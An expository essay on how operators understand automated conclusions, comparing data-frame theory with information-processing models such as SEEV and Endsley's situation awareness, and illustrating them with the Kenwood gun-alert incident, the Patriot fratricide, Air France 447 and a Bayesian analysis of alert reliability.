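# How Operators Make Sense of Automated Conclusions: Data-Frame Theory and Information-Processing Accounts

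## Operators, automated conclusions and what counts as understanding one

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have for half a century paid particular attention to people who supervise a machine instead of doing the task by hand. The machine often gives them a judgment, such as an alarm, a diagnosis, the classification of a target or a recommendation from an AI model. Two bodies of theory describe how they make sense of it. In information-processing accounts, people reach an understanding by processing incoming information in stages, within the limits of attention and memory. In data-frame theory, developed by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, people understand events by fitting data to a frame, which is a story, map, script or other structure they already hold. The frame in turn determines what they count as data.

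On the evening of October 20, 2025, a school principal in Maryland had to make sense of one such judgment. Camera software at Kenwood High School had flagged a student holding a bag of chips as possibly carrying a gun. Under the district's rules, trained safety staff review every alert and either validate it, which brings in the police, or cancel it. Principals receive the same messages only for awareness. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and reviewers canceled it within two minutes. The principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police drew their guns on the student. Maryland's inspector general for education later found, as The Banner reported, that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the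 link to the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

The principal missed one message and so misread another. Reviewers had already withdrawn a provisional match, but the principal took it for a live threat. Operators also accept conclusions that are false. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its operators shot the jet down. Both airmen died. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British defence ministry believed the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven Patriot engagements by US units in that campaign, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. The general who asked for Hawley's inquiry spoke of the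 crews' "absolute trust in automation."

Operators can also reject or miss a correct conclusion. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot referred to it. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the investigators doubted whether the crew had heard it at all, since pilots under that much stress and so absorbed in their displays may not have processed a sound. They also thought the crew might have taken the shaking and the noise of the air for signs of flying too fast. On earlier flights with similar speed faults, crews had heard brief stall warnings and tended to dismiss them as spurious. The pilots of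 Flight 447 may have done the same and wrongly rejected a correct conclusion. But if they never noticed the sound, a more believable warning would not have helped them.

### Readings, conclusions and the four functions of automation

An operator here is a person responsible for supervising, using or acting on the output of an automated system. The term covers the missile crew, the pilots and the principal, even though the principal never touched the software's controls. Supervision includes planning what the automation should do, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from the experience. In all three cases, the problems arose in monitoring and diagnosis.

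An automated conclusion is a machine's interpretation or recommendation, as opposed to a raw reading. On the Airbus, sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and computers compare it with a threshold that varies with speed. If the angle exceeds the threshold, a synthetic voice calls out a stall. The cockpit did not display the angle, so the pilots heard the warning without seeing the reading it was based on.

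The border between a reading and a conclusion is not sharp. An airspeed indicator already computes speed from air pressure, and Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that modern AI produces even the "perceived" state of the world by filtering data, discarding outliers and estimating uncertainty. A workable test is whether the operator still has to work out what the situation is, as with a reading, or has been given an answer, as with a conclusion.

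Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the standard vocabulary for describing automation in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing a decision, and acting. In an air-defense system, radar acquires information by detecting and tracking an object, software analyzes it by labeling the track a missile, the recommendation to fire is a choice of decision, and the launch is the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from a machine that offers no help to one that does everything without involving the human. Automated conclusions come from the two middle functions. An operator given the label "missile" must still decide whether to shoot, but one given a recommendation to shoot may never separately consider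 the label it is based on.

At Kenwood the machine only monitored and classified. People made every decision and took every action, and armed officers still confronted a boy with a snack. Parasuraman and colleagues based their four functions on a simplified model of human information processing. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The list is safest as a description of what the machine does, and it leaves open how the operator thinks.

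### Four senses of understanding a conclusion

Researchers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs intelligible to people, have not settled on an account of understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, lists this as one of them. For an operator reading an automated conclusion, "understanding" can mean at least four things.

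In one sense, understanding an automated conclusion means knowing its content and how firmly it is stated. The Kenwood alert amounted to "this image may contain a gun, review pending." A person who reads it as "there is a gun" has not understood it even in this modest sense.

Another way to understand a conclusion is to know its grounds, meaning the evidence and the rule that led from the evidence to the conclusion. These can stay unclear long after the event. A spokesperson for the software company attributed the Kenwood alert to the lighting on the chip bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The principal had an enlarged copy of the picture but could not have worked out either explanation from it.

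Understanding a conclusion can also mean knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them called for the police. A principal could know that figure without knowing how the software works, and it matters a great deal in judging how much weight to give a single unreviewed alert. Patriot crews had no equivalent information. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks, but operator training never covered this.

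The last part of understanding an automated conclusion is knowing what to do about it. For the principal, that meant leaving the alert to the reviewers or calling the district's safety office, and for the Air France pilots, it meant lowering the nose.

An operator can have any of these without the rest. Patriot crews drilled their routines until they were good at them, but gained little sense of when to withhold the response. The Airbus shows how hard the grounds for a warning can be to guess. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was correct, could then bring the warning back, and pulling up could silence it. A crew that knew what a stall was and how to recover from one, but did not know this rule, had reason to think that lowering the nose was a mistake.

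Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, instead separate comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and grade both from shallow to deep. For example, someone with shallow comprehension of a short program knows that it prints a counting song about bottles, while someone with deep enabledness can rewrite it so that it no longer prints "1 bottles." In this scheme, knowing a conclusion's content, grounds and likely error is comprehension, and knowing how to respond to it is enabledness. They argue that the two depend on each other and that complex actions regularly require some comprehension first.

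*Information That Matters* (2024) recounts Lim and Dey's list of the questions that users ask of a new system: what, why, why not, what if, and how to. The list matches the four senses fairly well, except that none of the five questions is directly about when the system is wrong. "What if" comes closest, since it concerns how the output would change with the input.

The gap matters because knowing the grounds for a conclusion takes different knowledge from knowing its likely error. An explanation of one prediction gives what philosophers call understanding-why, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* notes, while a simplified stand-in for the whole model gives an understanding of the model as an object. The two may draw on different mental abilities. An operator could follow the reasons for this afternoon's alert and still not know how the system performs at dusk. *Understanding-First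 AI Engineering* (2026) also separates understanding how an AI generates its outputs from understanding the phenomenon they are about, and adds that people with different responsibilities need different understanding. A reviewer who can cancel an alert needs a good grasp of the software's typical mistakes, while a principal who gets a copy for awareness mainly needs to know that it is a copy.

### Mental models and schemas

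Both traditions rely on the idea that people carry knowledge in organized form. One common term for this is a mental model, a person's internal representation of how a system works, used to explain and predict it. The anthropologist Willett Kempton described a household example in 1986. Some people think of a thermostat as a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace burn harder, and on a cold evening they turn the dial far past the temperature they want. Others think of it as a switch that runs the furnace until the room reaches the set temperature, so they see no point in doing this. The second group is right about ordinary furnaces. Both models yield predictions, and people keep the wrong one because the room does get warm. Schrills and Franke observe that when a neural network controls the heating, the old difficulty of knowing when and why the heater comes on becomes greater but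 remains the same kind of difficulty.

Some mental models are functional, covering how to use a thing, and others are structural, covering how its parts produce its behavior. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) uses this distinction to argue that a person may be able to observe a transparent process and replicate it step by step without understanding the underlying phenomenon.

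A schema is a general pattern of knowledge about a type of situation, built up from past cases. An office worker who has sat through many fire drills has a schema for the alarm in which the bell rings, everyone takes the stairs, waits ten minutes in the parking lot and goes back to work. When the bell rings, the worker assumes it is a drill before looking for smoke. The schema covers which events usually occur together, and the worker can have it without knowing how a smoke detector works. A mental model of the detector would support a different sort of inference, for instance that steam from the kitchen might have set it off. Writers do not distinguish strictly between the two terms, and the frame in data-frame theory includes much of both.

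### Where the two traditions come from

Information-processing accounts come from the psychology that developed alongside the computer. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, called cognitive science "a child of the 1950s" and held that psychology could join in only after it had freed itself from behaviorism, which confined the subject to observable behavior. Miller himself found that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory. As Harvard University's *George Armitage Miller* recounts, the number stays the same whether the items are binary digits (one bit each) or words from a list of a thousand (about ten bits each). The limit is therefore on the number of units, which Miller called chunks, and not on the amount of information. In 1958 Donald Broadbent described attention as a filter in front of a channel of limited capacity. By the time Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology*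 appeared in 1967, the standard picture was of information flowing through stages of input, processing and output. Miller's result did not quite fit that picture, because what counts as a chunk depends on what the person already knows.

The other line starts from that prior knowledge. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts," from memory. They shortened it, smoothed away the supernatural parts and turned canoes into boats, and Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory around a schema. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1975), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made the idea precise by defining a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots that particular facts must fill. The frame also includes information about how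 to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if the expectations fail. Minsky was writing about artificial intelligence, so this tradition also draws on computing. Neisser, in *Cognition and Reality* (1976), revised his earlier view and described perception as a cycle in which a schema directs exploration, exploration samples the world, and the sample alters the schema. In *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), Karl Weick applied the theme to working life, claiming that people under pressure look back over events for a plausible account and often settle for that over an accurate one.

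In the 1980s, Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard cases. Hutton (2019) reports in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise* that the commanders compared options at 12% of 156 decision points, while at 80% they matched the situation to a familiar one and did what had worked before. The interviews captured what commanders could report, so they may have missed comparisons too quick to notice. This study led to the recognition-primed decision model, and the branch of it that deals with situations that do not match, or suddenly stop matching, grew into data-frame theory. Hutton, summarizing this school, says that information-processing models give an "incomplete and incorrect understanding of cognitive work." Klein's own group was milder in 2003, calling the laboratory and field descriptions complementary. Some current work combines the two. Schrills and Franke build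 their model from control loops and take the human's part in setting goals and expectations from Klein's frame, though they present it as a framework that still needs testing.

Both traditions developed around people who interpret the world for themselves, such as a listener picking out one voice among several or a commander reading smoke. A person who receives an automated conclusion gets an interpretation that a machine has already made. Mica Endsley's information-processing account of situation awareness has three levels, perceiving, comprehending and projecting, and it is not obvious where a ready-made conclusion should enter. Data-frame theory describes six sensemaking activities, including questioning a frame and replacing it, and all of them depend on the operator having, or being able to find, a frame in which the conclusion means something. The two accounts may therefore differ on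 whether operators can understand an automated conclusion, and in which of the four senses.

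## Information-processing accounts: perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Information-processing accounts divide the interval between a signal and an operator's response into stages, and describe what happens to the information at each stage, how long that takes and how it can go wrong. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, surveyed these accounts in its *Technical Review of Human Performance Models and Taxonomies of Human Error* (2002) and judged that the best known was perhaps the one Christopher Wickens set out in 1992. Wickens is also one of the three researchers who proposed the four functions of automation.

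A conflict alert in air traffic control illustrates the stages. Suppose a controller is watching two airliners on converging paths. One is level at 34,000 feet, and the other is passing 31,500 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. Both aircraft's labels start to flash because software has extended their tracks a minute or two ahead and calculated that the pair will break the separation rule, which here requires five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

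### Wickens's stages

The flash first reaches the controller's eyes, and a short-term sensory store keeps a raw trace of it after the signal has stopped. This takes no conscious attention. According to the EUROCONTROL review, the trace lasts under a second for vision and up to eight seconds for sound. A controller who was looking elsewhere may therefore still catch a chime that has just ended, but the trace of a single flash will be gone.

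Perception then assigns the trace to a category, and many different signals can fall into the same one. In the review's example, a controller groups several kinds of aircraft as "fast jets" but can still tell them apart. The categories come from long-term memory, so the controller's knowledge and expectations affect perception. The earliest stage models, which followed Donald Broadbent's work in the 1950s, passed information in only one direction and left out experience and expectation. In later versions, processing runs upward from the signal and downward from prior knowledge at the same time. If the software often gives false alarms in one corner of the sector, the controller may recognize a flash there as a familiar alert before reading the labels.

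Some signals lead straight to a response. Information from the others goes into working memory, where people compare items and reason about them, and can hold material for seconds or minutes by rehearsing it. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell combined several experiments and estimated that the chance of recalling a single chunk halves after about 70 seconds, and of recalling three chunks after about 7 seconds. A controller keeping track of two call signs and two altitudes is already holding four chunks. Long-term memory relieves some of this load, because a controller who knows the sector well does not have to hold its routes and usual traffic in mind.

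Next the controller selects a response, such as stopping the climb, and carries it out by speaking to the crew. Wickens separates selecting from executing because each can fail without the other. A controller can make the right decision and then read out the wrong call sign, for example. Finally the result comes back as a new signal. In a passage quoted in *Human Factors in Simple and Complex Systems*, Wickens and C. M. Carswell write that the operator must "process the feedback from that action, assessing its effect on the environment." Here the feedback is the crew's reply and, some seconds later, an altitude reading that has stopped rising.

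Attention is a limited supply that perception, working memory and both response stages draw on. In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow distinguished two limits on performance. Performance is data-limited when the signal is too poor for more effort to help, as with a radio call lost in static. It is resource-limited when the signal is good enough but other tasks are using the attention it needs. A brighter alert helps a controller who could not make out the old one, but does much less for a controller who saw it and had no capacity left to think about it. Wickens later argued that attention consists of several partly separate resources. Spatial and verbal material draw on different ones, and so do perceiving and acting, which is one reason designers use spoken warnings for people whose eyes are busy.

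### Where the operator looks

A visual alert can do nothing until the operator's eyes reach it. Wickens and colleagues developed a model called SEEV to predict where people look among many changing displays. As Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, state it, the formula is

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

AOI stands for an area of interest, such as a display or window. The capital letters stand for properties of that area. Salience (S) is how strongly an event there stands out, effort (EF) is how far the eyes or head must move to get there, expectancy (EX) is how often something changes there, and value (V) is how much the information matters to the current tasks. Effort is the only property that makes the operator less likely to look there. The lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each property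 affects where this operator looks.

Gore and colleagues built the formula into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates people working in settings such as a cockpit, and gave each term a scale. Effort is the angle between the current point of gaze and the new one divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. Expectancy is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, for none, low, moderate or high. Salience depends on the kind of event, from 1 for a change that adds no brightness to 4 for repeated flashing, and a display with no alert has none. Value is found by multiplying the worth of each task by the display's importance to that task and adding the results. In their example, a pilot has to avoid collisions, worth 0.8, and hold speed and heading, worth 0.2. The front window has an importance of 0.6 for the collision task and 0.1 for the other, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. The navigation display contributes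 only to speed and heading and has a value of 0.08.

Now set all the weights to 1 and suppose that the front window is 18 degrees away, with moderate expectancy. Its score is −0.2 + 0.67 + 0.5, or 0.97. The navigation display is 9 degrees away, with low expectancy, and scores −0.1 + 0.33 + 0.08, or 0.31, so the pilot looks out of the window. If a proximity warning begins to flash on the navigation display, salience adds 4 and the eyes go there at once. But suppose that the warning is a line of text that changes, without getting brighter, on a panel 90 degrees away where nothing ever happens. With the same value of 0.08, its score is 1 − 1 + 0 + 0.08, and the window still wins. (The results are scores to be compared with one another, since nothing in the sum keeps them between 0 and 1.)

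The model's predictions have matched data fairly well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) collected 25 studies that reported how often pilots missed unexpected events in cockpit simulators, and found that the miss rates correlated at 0.73 with those predicted by a version of SEEV extended to noticing. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that design standards for warnings concentrate on salience, such as an alert's brightness, which is only one of the model's four terms. The operator's tasks and the surrounding display also affect whether anyone notices the warning.

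SEEV predicts where operators look and, in its extended form, what they notice, but it explains little about how they understand what they see. In MIDAS, an object inside the cockpit passes from "undetected" to "detected" to "comprehended" according to how visible it is and how long the simulated eye rests on it. That may be adequate for a fuel gauge, but a controller could stare at two flashing labels for a full minute without working out why they were flashing.

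### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness deals with that further step. Endsley defined the term in 1988 and set out the full model in 1995, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. At Level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements of the situation. At Level 2, the person combines them into an understanding of what is going on and how it bears on their goals. At Level 3, the person projects how the situation will develop in the near future. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review for the US military, distinguishes situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, which is the process of reaching it. The literature often blurs this distinction.

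Endsley adopted the limits identified by earlier models. Attention limits how many elements a person can take in, and working memory limits how much a novice can combine and project. Experienced people use knowledge from long-term memory to get around these limits, which would otherwise make a busy sector impossible to control. They use a mental model of the traffic, the sector and the equipment to judge which elements deserve attention, how they fit together and what tends to follow. They also draw on schemata, Endsley's term for stored patterns of typical system states. When a controller recognizes that the present traffic matches a schema, they can comprehend the situation and project what will follow with little use of working memory. The schema also supplies default values for whatever the controller has not checked, which saves effort but causes trouble when the case is unusual.

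Goals affect all three levels. A controller who is trying to get departures away quickly and one who is trying to keep traffic clear of a thunderstorm will look at different things on the same screen and interpret them differently. An alert can also make the controller drop one goal for another. In the model, decisions and actions follow situation awareness and are separate from it, so a person may understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly. The action changes the situation, the controller perceives the change, and the cycle begins again. Critics nonetheless argue that such models are linear and portray the operator as passive.

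That charge does fit some early computer versions. The National Research Council describes programs from the 1980s that used rules of the form "if these events occur, the situation is S." They performed poorly, partly because they reasoned only from events to situations, ignored uncertainty, and had no memory. The review recommends also reasoning from situations to events, using a supposed situation to list the events to expect and replacing it if the actual events match poorly. It notes that descriptive models such as Endsley's identify the important factors but do not support a quantitative simulation of how people turn cues into assessments. SEEV's errors can be measured, but it is harder to say what result would count against the three levels.

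### One alert through the three levels

At Level 1, the controller perceives that two labels are flashing, which aircraft they belong to, and that one aircraft is level at 34,000 feet while the other is at 31,500 feet and climbing.

Level 2 requires information that is not in the alert. A few minutes ago the controller cleared the climbing aircraft to 33,000 feet and no higher. Some conflict-alert software has no record of clearances and extends the present climb in a straight line. A controller who knows the software works this way understands that the aircraft will come too close to the other one only if it keeps climbing. Without that knowledge, the controller is puzzled, because the clearance appears to rule out the conflict.

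At Level 3, the controller projects that the aircraft, at its present rate, will reach 33,000 feet in 45 seconds. If it levels off there, the two aircraft will pass exactly 1,000 feet apart and the alert will stop by itself. If the crew misheard the clearance as 35,000, the aircraft will continue climbing through 33,000 and the conflict will be real. The controller cannot tell from the screen which case this is, and has less than a minute to ask the crew what altitude they are climbing to.

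The controller perceives the alert as one more Level 1 element, but it is already a projection, and the software has done a version of all three levels' work to produce it. The controller then has to work backward to the altitudes, the climb rate and the rule behind it. A controller who simply accepts the alert has the content of a Level 3 judgment without the Level 2 understanding that would show when to doubt it. Researchers studying agent transparency have tried to close this gap by having the machine display its perception, reasoning and projection in a form modeled on Endsley's levels.

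In the terms used earlier for understanding, a controller who reads the alert correctly knows its content. To know its grounds and its likely error, the controller also has to know that the software extends tracks in straight lines, which a short training session could teach.

### Measuring awareness by stopping the clock

Endsley's main measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays and asks questions covering all three levels. Controllers might have to mark the aircraft on an empty map of the sector, name those that are not following their clearances, and say which pairs will lose separation if they stay on course. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record at the moment of the freeze. The questions are based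 on interviews in which experienced operators break their work down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs.

Stopping people in the middle of a task might disturb the awareness being measured, and blanking the screen might turn the questions into a memory test. Endsley examined both possibilities with pilots in simulated air combat. Pilots' answers were no worse five or six minutes after a freeze than directly after it, and trials with freezes went about as well as trials without them. In related work, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft at a freeze were three times as likely to shoot it down later. Francis Durso and colleagues were not satisfied and designed SPAM, which leaves the displays on and times the operator's answers, because they considered knowing where to find a fact a form of awareness too. In a 2021 review of 243 studies,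 Endsley reported that SAGAT detected differences between conditions 94% of the time and SPAM 64% of the time, and that the two were about equally good at predicting performance. The 94% is probably an overestimate, because Endsley invented SAGAT and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, used the technique on air traffic controllers who watched replays of real traffic in which controllers had let aircraft get too close together. When the replay stopped, the participants could account for only about two-thirds of the aircraft on the screen, and they did worse on details such as speed. As traffic grew heavier, they seemed to drop less important aircraft and facts, as a theory of limited attention predicts. Because all the participants were only watching, the study cannot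 show how much of the loss came from the passive role. The experiments on people who are out of the loop address the comparison between watching and controlling.

SAGAT also has a particular weakness with automated conclusions, because it scores the operator's answers against the truth. If a conflict alert is correct and the controller repeats it when the simulation freezes, the controller gets full marks for projection without having projected anything. To find out whether the operator understood the alert, an experimenter would have to ask what it was based on, or include trials in which it was wrong.

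### Where pilots' awareness fails

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley classified 262 errors to see which level fails most often. The errors came from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential NASA program that collects accounts of problems from US aviation staff. Jones and Endsley placed 76.3% of the errors at Level 1, 20.3% at Level 2 and 3.4% at Level 3. In the largest group, 35.1% of all errors, the information was available but the person did not monitor or observe it. In another 13.0%, the information was not available. The Level 2 errors mostly involved a poor or missing mental model (6.9% of all errors), the wrong mental model (6.5%), or too much reliance on default values (4.6%).

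These figures give only weak support for putting most effort into displays, though designers have often read them that way because three-quarters of the errors seem to lie in perception. Reporting is voluntary, and the EUROCONTROL review warns that people report incidents "in very selective ways." A pilot who overlooks an altitude setting usually finds out because a controller calls, but one who misjudges a situation without consequence may never know there was anything to report. Errors of understanding and projection are therefore probably undercounted, by an unknown amount.

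Coding the errors adds uncertainty, because an analyst has to decide from a short narrative at which level a failure began, and the levels overlap. If a crew does not check its airspeed because it believes the autothrottle, which controls engine power, is holding it, a coder can record a failure to observe available data (Level 1) or a wrong mental model of the automation (Level 2). The two classifications call for different remedies. Flight 447 is similarly hard to classify, even with a cockpit voice recording, because the crew may never have heard the stall warning (Level 1) or may have heard and dismissed it (Level 2). Since the categories come from Endsley's theory and every error is assigned to one of them, the count cannot test whether awareness really has three levels.

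### Analysts, who have days instead of seconds

A related set of models describes how intelligence analysts, investigators and researchers reach an understanding of questions that may take them weeks, whereas controllers and pilots deal with alerts in seconds. These models come from the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, where Card, who had helped measure how fast working memory fades, was applying the same kind of analysis to the time and effort that larger tasks take.

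*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), by Daniel Russell, Mark Stefik, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, describes a group that had to design a general training course on laser printers from material about many different models. The group needed a representation, a common scheme of parts and functions for organizing the facts about each printer. The paper describes this work as a loop in which people look for a promising representation, then go through the material and encode it in that form. Some material does not fit, and some slots in the scheme stay empty. People respond to this "residue" by revising the representation and encoding again. Each operation takes time, and people change representations to shorten the whole task. In the printer case, finding and extracting the data took most of the time, so a tool that sped up that step would have saved more time than a better way of drawing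 the result.

In 2005 Pirolli and Card extended this to intelligence analysis, drawing on interviews with analysts and observation of their work. They divide the process into two main loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches outside sources, puts whatever might be relevant into a "shoebox," and extracts passages from it into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges the evidence into a schema, such as a timeline or a chart of who knows whom, develops hypotheses from it, and writes up a case for a client. Work can move in either direction at every step. An analyst tracing illegal purchases of machine parts may go from invoices to a network of companies to a theory about the buyer. If a colleague then doubts the theory, the analyst may return to the evidence file and perhaps look for new sources.

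Limits of attention and memory also constrain analysts in Pirolli and Card's model. When foraging, analysts must choose between scanning more documents and reading fewer closely, and Pirolli and Card expected them to miss things either way. In the sensemaking loop, people can consider only a few pieces of evidence and a few hypotheses at a time. They tend to come up with too few alternatives and to look for support for the hypothesis they already have. Pirolli and Card offered the model as a preliminary description to show where software could help. The model is not supported by a correlation like the one for SEEV, and researchers have used it mainly to guide tool design.

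Software that delivers a finished hypothesis does the work of both loops. The analyst does not have to search for, extract or arrange the evidence, but misses what those steps would have taught, such as which documents looked doubtful and which facts fitted nowhere. Checking the hypothesis means going back through those steps, which is easier if the software kept its evidence file and a record of the facts that did not fit. If it kept neither, checking may take nearly as much work as doing the analysis from the beginning, and an analyst short of time has a strong reason not to try.

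### What the accounts require of an operator

On these accounts, an operator can understand an automated conclusion only if the right information arrives in time, the workload leaves enough attention to think about that information, and the operator has an adequate mental model of the system that produced the conclusion. The Kenwood principal, who missed the cancellation, lacked timely information, and the Patriot crews lacked an adequate mental model. Practical remedies for such failures include a cancellation that replaces the original alert on the phone, fewer simultaneous tasks, and training that covers the machine's typical mistakes.

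The third condition is only as demanding as the meaning of "adequate." Kempton's householders got by with a wrong model of the thermostat because it predicted well enough for their purposes. A controller needs a one-sentence rule about straight-line tracks. For a system whose behavior can't be summarized so briefly, the only standard the accounts give is that the operator's model must support correct comprehension and projection, and whether it does is what an experimenter would be trying to find out.

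The first condition also depends on someone deciding beforehand which information matters. SEEV needs a value for each display, and SAGAT needs a list of the elements that matter. Researchers get both from experts who already know what kind of situation it is. When the controller's two aircraft converge, everyone agrees that altitude and climb rate are the relevant facts. An operator who does not yet know what sort of event is unfolding has no such list, and has to work out what counts as information while trying to understand the event.

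## Weighing a machine's verdict as evidence

Many control rooms work from a list of possible events that engineers drew up in advance, such as a pump being faulty or two aircraft coming too close. Researchers can use such a list to state the information-processing view in numbers. They treat the machine's verdict as one piece of evidence of known quality, which operators should combine with their prior knowledge and their own observations.

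### What an alert is worth

Suppose that software checks the pumps in a chemical plant and sounds an alert when it detects a fault. It alerts for 90% of real faults (its hit rate) and in 5% of checks on fault-free pumps (its false-alarm rate). The probability that an alert is right also depends on how common faults are, so it can be lower than 90%.

If 1 check in 100 involves a fault, then 10,000 checks include 100 faults, and the software catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 checks produce 495 false alarms, so only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are real. In an older plant where 1 check in 10 involves a fault, the same software produces 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so about 67% of its alerts are real.

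Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds. An alert is 18 times as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. In the newer plant, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, or the same 15% chance. The operator then inspects the pump and finds nothing unusual. If that is four times as likely with a sound pump as with a faulty one, the odds fall to 1:22, and the chance of a fault is about 4%. In the older plant, the same inspection leaves the chance of a fault at 33%.

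The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In the newer plant, 10 of the 9,415 checks that raised no alarm were of faulty pumps, so a pump that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty.

The decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. At odds of 1 to 22 that there is a fault, stopping the pump is the right choice if missing a fault is more than 22 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Sometimes the operator can skip most of the arithmetic by using the record of past alerts. Fewer than 1% of the gun alerts in the Kenwood school district called for the police, and that figure already reflects both the software's quality and the rarity of guns in schools.

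### Setting the threshold for two

The software's two error rates are linked. On each check it measures the strength of the evidence for a fault and sounds if this exceeds a set value, the response criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more faults and also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists of perception developed in the 1950s, separates the choice of criterion from sensitivity, or how well the detector tells the two states apart. The usual measure is

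d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. In the simplest version, the evidence from faulty pumps and from sound ones forms two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. The pump software has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9.

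Engineers could lower the software's criterion until it catches 98% of faults. With d′ unchanged, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 19%. Over 10,000 checks in the newer plant, the software would catch eight more faults and send the operator to a fault-free pump about 1,400 more times.

The operator also has a criterion for declaring a fault, and Robinson and Sorkin (1985) worked out how it should change with the machine's report. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator in the newer plant should declare a fault after an alert only if their own inspection favors one by more than 5.5 to 1. Without an alert, their inspection would have to favor a fault by about 940 to 1.

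In the same year, Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the machine and the human as a single detection system whose two parts watch noisy and partly correlated channels. Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the human monitors. An operator with 585 alerts to check may inspect each one properly, but one with 2,000 probably cannot, and a hurried glance no longer supports odds of 4 to 1. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the machine's criterion to suit the operator's workload.

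### Crying wolf

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means responding when the alert sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle the two should be independent, because compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are real (15% in the newer plant) and reliance on the share of silences that are safe (99.9%).

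Operators do not keep compliance (acting on an alarm) separate from reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In their experiments, misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both. Operators who had grown tired of false alarms also trusted the silences less, although a false alarm is no reason to think that the system misses things.

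False alarms can still do less harm than misses. In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots held a cursor steady with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alerts were right about 75% of the time. In one experiment the errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, and in the other there were four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alerts less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and held the cursor steadier, probably because they didn't have to check the display while it was quiet.

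That result seems to favor a low criterion, although Wickens and Colcombe themselves conclude from Sorkin and Woods that a human-machine pair outperforms the human alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. The base rate may explain the difference. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, so even the system prone to false alarms was right in 42 of its 58 alerts. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alerts are false.

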